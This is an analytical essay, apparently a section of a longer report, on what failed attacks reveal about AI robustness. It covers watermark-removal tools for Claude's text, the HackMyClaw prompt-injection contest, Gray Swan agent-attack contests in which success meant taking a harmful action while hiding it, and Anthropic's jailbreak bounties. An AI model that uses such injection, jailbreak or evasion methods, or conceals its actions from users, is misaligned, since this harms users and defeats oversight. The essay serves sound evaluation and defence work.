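In August 2026, a dispute arose over Claude's text watermark, whose detector nobody outside Anthropic could query. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported that removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. Claims of success were common, but nobody could verify them without access to the detector.

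Many of the tools removed hidden characters or metadata (information attached to a file). Anthropic's watermark uses neither, so removing them would have left it intact. Rewriting is more promising. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes the watermark, but light editing probably doesn't.

Guillaume Meyer, a Paris-based entrepreneur, made the most popular tool. On 13 August SC Media reported that he admitted its rewriting function did not yet work. Six days later, *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tool as rewriting the text, so Meyer may have fixed it in between. The first version had taken him about five hours, and the project had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars show interest in the tool, but hardly any of the people who gave them could have known whether it worked.

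Milis and colleagues considered the rewriting done by Meyer's tool equivalent to their own blind rephrasing, which removed the mark in 70% to 95% of cases in their main comparison. It is therefore plausible that the tool often works, but those figures come from other watermarks and a different language model. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

Some people may have run text through a watermark remover when it had no watermark. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August, but Anthropic's explanation of 14 August refers to "future Claude models". These users would have had no way to notice that their text was unmarked.

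The public evidence therefore did not let a developer show that his tool had removed the watermark, or let Anthropic's supporters show that the watermark had survived such tools. Skynet's message at least had a known result on two known models.

Anthropic has since let regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and certain other groups apply to use the detector in a private preview, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anyone can check files for Anthropic's signed metadata, but that check doesn't detect the watermark in text. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the watermark in late November.

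A researcher with access could now settle much of the argument, but would have to check each text before and after using a remover. Anthropic lists several other reasons why Claude's text may have no detectable mark, such as a passage that is too short or, for some older models, unusual settings. Without the first check, the researcher would credit the remover with erasing marks that were never there.

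### A claim the public could test

Both Google and OpenAI have adopted SynthID's image watermark, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). In April 2026 a developer claimed to have defeated the watermark, and Google disputed the claim. The public can check images for SynthID marks, so outsiders could run altered images through the checker instead of relying on either side.

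Even so, a few images that pass the public check would not prove that the method works reliably. The developer might have chosen the best results, and altering an image heavily enough will destroy almost any watermark. A fair test would use a random set of images, first confirm that each had a watermark, and report how many lost it and how much the images changed. Google could also have a more sensitive private detector, as in the split-key proposal, which might find watermarks that the public checker misses.

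The same checker would help an attacker improve his method, but keeping it private would not necessarily stop him. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, a tool that removes image watermarks even if the attacker doesn't know the secret scheme. An image watermark has to be invisible and survive changes such as cropping. Urs Hengartner, a computer scientist at the university, explains that these requirements greatly limit where a company can put the watermark.

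### AVCheck and private practice

AVCheck let malware authors find out which antivirus products would detect a file before they released it. They could test files privately, whereas testing a file on VirusTotal risks exposing it to security researchers.

In May 2025, Dutch police took AVCheck offline, working with authorities in the United States and Finland. US prosecutors said investigators had made undercover purchases from the seized sites and found links to ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment.

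Each time AVCheck reported that an antivirus product had detected a customer's file, an attack had failed without any defender learning of it. The customer could revise the file and check it again until it passed, so the first version to reach a victim might be one that every product missed. Public records would then include the successful attack but none of the failed attempts before it.

Closing AVCheck made it slower or more expensive for attackers to find files that evade antivirus products, which reduces current risk for as long as they lack a good substitute. They can still buy the products and test files on their own computers, although covering dozens of products this way takes more work. The closure didn't make any product more robust, since a file that could already evade a product could still evade it afterward.

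Skynet's author had an easier option, because OpenAI sold access to both models that Check Point Research used. He could have tested his message on them before anyone found the file, but the message's poor quality suggests that he didn't.

### Making queries less useful

An operator can limit how often people use a detector instead of hiding it completely. At 50 checks a day, Charmer's 18,827 queries for a single text would take more than a year, unless the attacker opened more accounts. But the attacker who rephrased watermarked text and saw only the detector's verdict needed just a handful of checks, and a rewriting model such as MASH may need none after training. The limit would also inconvenience a teacher with 120 essays to mark.

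Returning a verdict instead of a score is simpler, and in the watermark experiment it removed nearly all the benefit of using the detector to guide word edits. But honest users lose information too. A teacher who sees only "AI-written" can't tell whether the text barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it, and may accuse a student on weak evidence. A detector could show "inconclusive" for borderline cases, but that would also let an attacker know he was getting close.

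Milis and colleagues also suggest answering by coin flip when a text is near the threshold, but they did not test this. If the detector flips a new coin each time, an attacker can submit the same text repeatedly and learn from the varying answers that it is borderline. The software could avoid this by always giving the same answer to the same text, but the attacker could then make trivial changes and ask again. Honest users would sometimes get a wrong answer that the operator had deliberately introduced.

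An operator can also look for repeated queries, such as 30 versions of one essay from the same account in an hour. This should catch clumsy searches, but a student who honestly revises an essay and checks each draft would look much the same. It would also work less well against an attacker who trains a rewriting model on thousands of unrelated texts, because no two of the queries need to be alike. It would miss an attacker who practises on a different detector. Gu and colleagues found that attacks trained on two of their open detectors also worked well on a third, although attacks trained on the third did not work on the other two.

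A more aggressive defence is to return misleading scores. Javeri and colleagues' method leaves the classifier's top answer unchanged but alters its probabilities so that comparing them leads the attacker in the wrong direction. On small colour images, it cut one attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 87.8% to 4.2%, with no loss of accuracy. The success rates of the other five attacks fell to between 0.9% and 38.6%.

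Javeri and colleagues also tested their defence on a different classifier against two adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around such defences. The stronger one succeeded on 30.1% of images against their defence and 40.5% against a rival defence called AAA. On the same classifier, AAA had done better than their defence against both ordinary versions of the attack, and it did slightly better against the weaker adaptive one. A test using only the ordinary attacks would therefore have favoured AAA, even though the stronger adaptive attack beat it more often.

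The method also makes the scores less accurate for everyone else. On a collection of larger photographs, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, which means about 29 percentage points moved from some answers to others. This doesn't affect users who only want to know what is in the picture, but it could badly mislead those who use the probability to decide whether a person should check the answer. Because the top answer never changes, the method does nothing against attacks that use only that answer.

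Operators can instead retrain the detector on the attacker's output. Gu and colleagues report that this cut their attack's average success rate from 92% to nearly zero, but reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 18.7% on average. As with Lowd and Meek's retrained spam filters, a harder test would be to train a new attack against the retrained detector.

Keeping a detector completely secret avoids most of these problems and can reduce current risk by denying attackers feedback, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out how robust the detector is. Someone who hears that an attack on a secret detector failed can't repeat the attack, change it slightly or check that the detector was working. The company may have done all this privately, but outsiders have to trust its account.

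Giving independent testers access to the detector is better than full secrecy or a public score. The testers could measure the worst case with full access to the detector's internals, then repeat the attack with only the answers that ordinary users see. They could publish the success rate and number of queries at each level of access without publishing the altered texts. The company would have to let them report bad results and make as many queries as a determined attacker would.

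## Open contests on live systems

An organisation can get more attackers than a few chosen testers by holding an open contest, in which anyone may attack a working system, usually for a prize. The organiser can count failed attacks as well as successful ones, which avoids much of the bias in public records of attacks. If nobody succeeds, the contest provides thousands of failures, whereas the Skynet report had only a few. How much evidence of robustness the extra failures add depends on who the attackers were and what they could learn from each attempt.

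### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a language model handle a person's email and files. Its only special defence was about 15 lines of instructions, which told it never to reveal the file or run commands from emails. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and the secrets never leaked.

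If the emails were independent and equally likely to work, the rule of three puts the success rate below 3/6,000, or 0.05% per email, at 95% confidence. After a single email the bound would have been 95%, so the extra failures add a lot on these assumptions. But if the rate were exactly 0.05%, another 10,000 emails would almost certainly include a success:

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{10{,}000}\approx 99\%$$

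The true rate may be far below the bound. Even at a tenth of the bound, an attacker who sent 10,000 emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

The emails were not independent, though. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and different people may have had the same idea. The bound rises quickly if we count people or distinct ideas instead of emails.

| What counts as one attempt | Number that failed | 95% upper bound on success rate |
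|---|---|---|
| An email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| A person, however many emails they sent | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| An email sent before Fiu recognised the exercise | 500 | 0.6% |
| A distinct idea, if there were 100 | 100 | 3% |
| A skilled attacker, if 1% of the people were skilled | 20 | 14% |

The numbers in the last two rows are only illustrations, because Irarrázaval does not report how many distinct ideas or skilled attackers there were.

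Attackers also had little feedback. Fiu could send email, but Irarrázaval had told it not to reply without his approval. According to the contest page, HackMyClaw (2026), a failed attempt would get no answer, and Fiu checked its mail every three hours. Silence usually meant failure, but it could also mean that Fiu had not read the email yet. Google also suspended Fiu's account for three days because of the unusual traffic. Irarrázaval would have liked Fiu to answer every email but could not afford it. He thinks an attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 separate attempts. The control experiment by Jain and colleagues supports this view, since only the attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won any battles.

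The lack of replies can't explain the whole result. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a similar contest against an email assistant, in which some attacks succeeded even though entrants could not read the model's answers. The grand prize winner pointed out that a real attacker would test on their own accounts first. Irarrázaval's entrants could have done this too, because he named the model and published Fiu's configuration, but nobody knows how many did.

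Fiu also had more reason to be suspicious than it would in a real attack, where the malicious message would normally arrive among ordinary mail. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. hentrep (2026) had posted the contest to the discussion site Hacker News under the title *HackMyClaw*, and on the first day a commenter there predicted that the defender would win because Fiu was reading emails in batches, so the crude attempts would make the subtle ones more obvious. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise, and later found that a batch starting with obvious attacks did make Fiu more suspicious of the rest. He changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context, but does not say how many of the 6,000 emails arrived after that.

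Irarrázaval's first report, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), adds that Fiu started skipping emails after a few hundred attacks and that he had to restart it several times. When someone congratulated Fiu on the contest's popularity, it replied that the message could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant this wary may be hard to fool, but it may also handle normal email badly. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's contest, measures how often each defence wrongly flagged emails in a set of 1,000 from the former energy company Enron. Irarrázaval reports no comparable test.

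He concludes that prompt injection is still a real problem and that he wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions, but that he is "considerably more optimistic" than before. The evidence supports much of this. Thousands of people each sent a few emails to a strong model and failed to trick it, which is good evidence that casual attacks on a similar assistant currently pose little risk. His claim that simple instructions work with a powerful model has less support because he didn't test Fiu without the instructions or with a weaker model, though he did see the model refer to them in its reasoning.

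The result also doesn't extend to Opus 4.6 in other systems, such as the graphical interface in which VentureBeat reported many successful prompt injections. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI security, agrees that AI companies' training seems to have made these attacks much harder. But he warns that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and he still advises against using AI where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

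### Contests that attackers won

Attackers have done much better in larger contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. They eventually got every model to do every kind of forbidden thing the contest covered. An AI judge gave the first verdict on each submission, and experts from government AI institutes could settle appeals.

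Gray Swan's contest drew about as many people as Irarrázaval's, but they made an average of 900 attempts each, compared with three, and saw the agents' responses immediately. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%. This counts against the view of some people on Hacker News that Fiu was safe partly because email is a narrow channel for an attack. The contests' results more likely differed because Gray Swan's participants made more attempts, got feedback and faced weaker models.

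A later Gray Swan contest allows a closer comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of this out of its final reply. Claude Opus 4.5, the model just before Fiu's, was the hardest to attack, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding. At that rate, 6,000 emails would produce about 30 successes, so luck can't explain why Irarrázaval's contest had none.

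Opus 4.6 may be more resistant. But Gray Swan's entrants also saw the whole conversation before the attack, knew which action they had to cause, and got live feedback. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually know much less. They had also asked the AI companies to turn off any extra filters, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of scenario. Entrants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. A contest that used only one of the other 24 would have reported no successes against a model that people had beaten about 60 times elsewhere. The model faced about 320 attempts per scenario on average, so entrants would probably have beaten it in some of those 24 if the contest had run longer. Irarrázaval's contest had a single scenario, and Fiu's instructions named the file that attackers wanted.

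Having many entrants does not guarantee many good ideas. One entrant wrote all 63 texts in a group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, successes became more frequent at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an effective approach. A contest that ends after 6,000 attempts could easily miss such a discovery.

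Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because the conditions favoured the attacker. That is reasonable only for attackers no better than the entrants. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, built by OpenAI, that achieved a higher average success rate than human attackers on this contest's scenarios. A human contest can therefore underestimate how well automated attacks would do, though these can also miss what people find.

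### One defence with different outcomes

Anthropic has held public contests to test successive versions of one defence, Constitutional Classifiers. These detectors check what users send to a model and what it replies, and block dangerous scientific information. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a set of written rules, or "constitution". Contestants tried to find a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject.

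*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first contest, a bug bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unprotected model. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports showed partial success, with answers to more than six of the questions.

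The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which probably helped it block attacks but made it impractical to sell. Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In fixed tests, no single way of disguising the ten questions got answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the new version would also withstand universal jailbreaks.

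Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long online demonstration that February, in which participants tried to get an updated system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. By then 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody had got through all eight questions.

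The new version's lower refusal rate may not be the only reason for the different outcomes, because the contests also had different questions, participants and feedback. In the bounty, most attackers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. In the demonstration, attackers learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic notes that a real criminal would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

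*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four more versions. In the table, a serious break is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
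| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None in full detail |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the number of failed attempts was a poor guide to what more capable attackers could do.

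The production system has faced only 198,000 attempts, about a third as many. At its earlier rate, the previous generation would have had about a 32% chance of showing no universal jailbreak in that many attempts, so the absence of one is only about three times as likely for a perfect system. The single serious break is not much stronger evidence of an improvement over the two-stage system, which at its earlier rate would have averaged 1.7 in the same number of attempts. Still, the production system refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its good result can't come from refusing nearly everything, as the prototype's might have.

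### What a report of a failed contest should state

A reader needs more than the number of attempts to judge a failed contest. The table lists what else a report should state, with Irarrázaval's contest as an example.

| What to state | Irarrázaval's contest |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Over 6,000 emails, some of which Fiu skipped |
| Distinct attackers | Over 2,000 people |
| Attackers' skill | Not measured |
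| Incentives | $1,000 for the first person to get the secret, but no more than $500 before 26 February |
| Feedback | Normally none after a failure |
| System version | Claude Opus 4.6, with a change in how it read emails partway through |
| Definition of success | Getting the contents of the secret file |
| Search for silent successes | None described |

A contest needs to define who counts as a participant and what counts as an attempt. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active only if they had made at least 15 queries and the classifier had blocked them at least three times. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates before counting attempts. Both choices are sensible, because a contest that counts every visitor and every repeated message will look like a much harder test than it was.

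Incentives help readers judge how hard people tried. At least 4,000 of the emails to Fiu arrived while the prize was $500 or less, and a skilled attacker with a reliable method might have found a better use for it. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues offered $8,000 for first place and $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which gave people a reason to keep working on a challenge after someone had beaten it.

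Attackers' skill is difficult to measure directly, but an organiser can gauge it by also giving the same attackers a weaker system. Irarrázaval says he would include weaker models next time. Dziemian and colleagues had this comparison. The entrants who struggled against Opus 4.5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, which makes the low success rate against Opus 4.5 much more convincing than it would have been alone.

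If the system changes during a contest, the report should give separate counts for each version. Otherwise, failed attacks on an early, overcautious version will make the final version look better tested than it is.

Changing only the definition of success can change the result. Only about a quarter of the attacks that made Opus 4.5 take the harmful action also met the other conditions, which were mostly about hiding it. Counting the action alone would raise the success rate from 0.5% to about 2%, and a user who loses money because of an attack may not care whether the agent mentioned it. Jain and colleagues show a similar effect in a competition with 18,422 recorded battles. Attackers initially won 23%, but only 14% after the researchers removed wins caused by technical faults and applied stricter checks.

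Attacks that rely on technical faults shouldn't always be excluded from the results. One report in Anthropic's first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifier, which is fair when assessing the classifier alone. But it should count in any claim about the whole system, because an attacker can use any weakness that gets them the information.

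Organisers also need a way to find successes that nobody reports. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, entrants chose which attempts to submit for judging and submitted only about a quarter of them, so the count may leave out some that worked. Anthropic reviewed its automatic grader's records and found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Someone who made Fiu leak the secret would probably have claimed the prize, but an attack that made it run a command or change its own files would have won nothing. Organisers could look for such cases by checking the assistant's outgoing traffic and file changes, and by having someone review a random sample of apparently failed attempts.

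Some of those attempts are also worth repeating. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, so some recorded failures would presumably succeed on another try.
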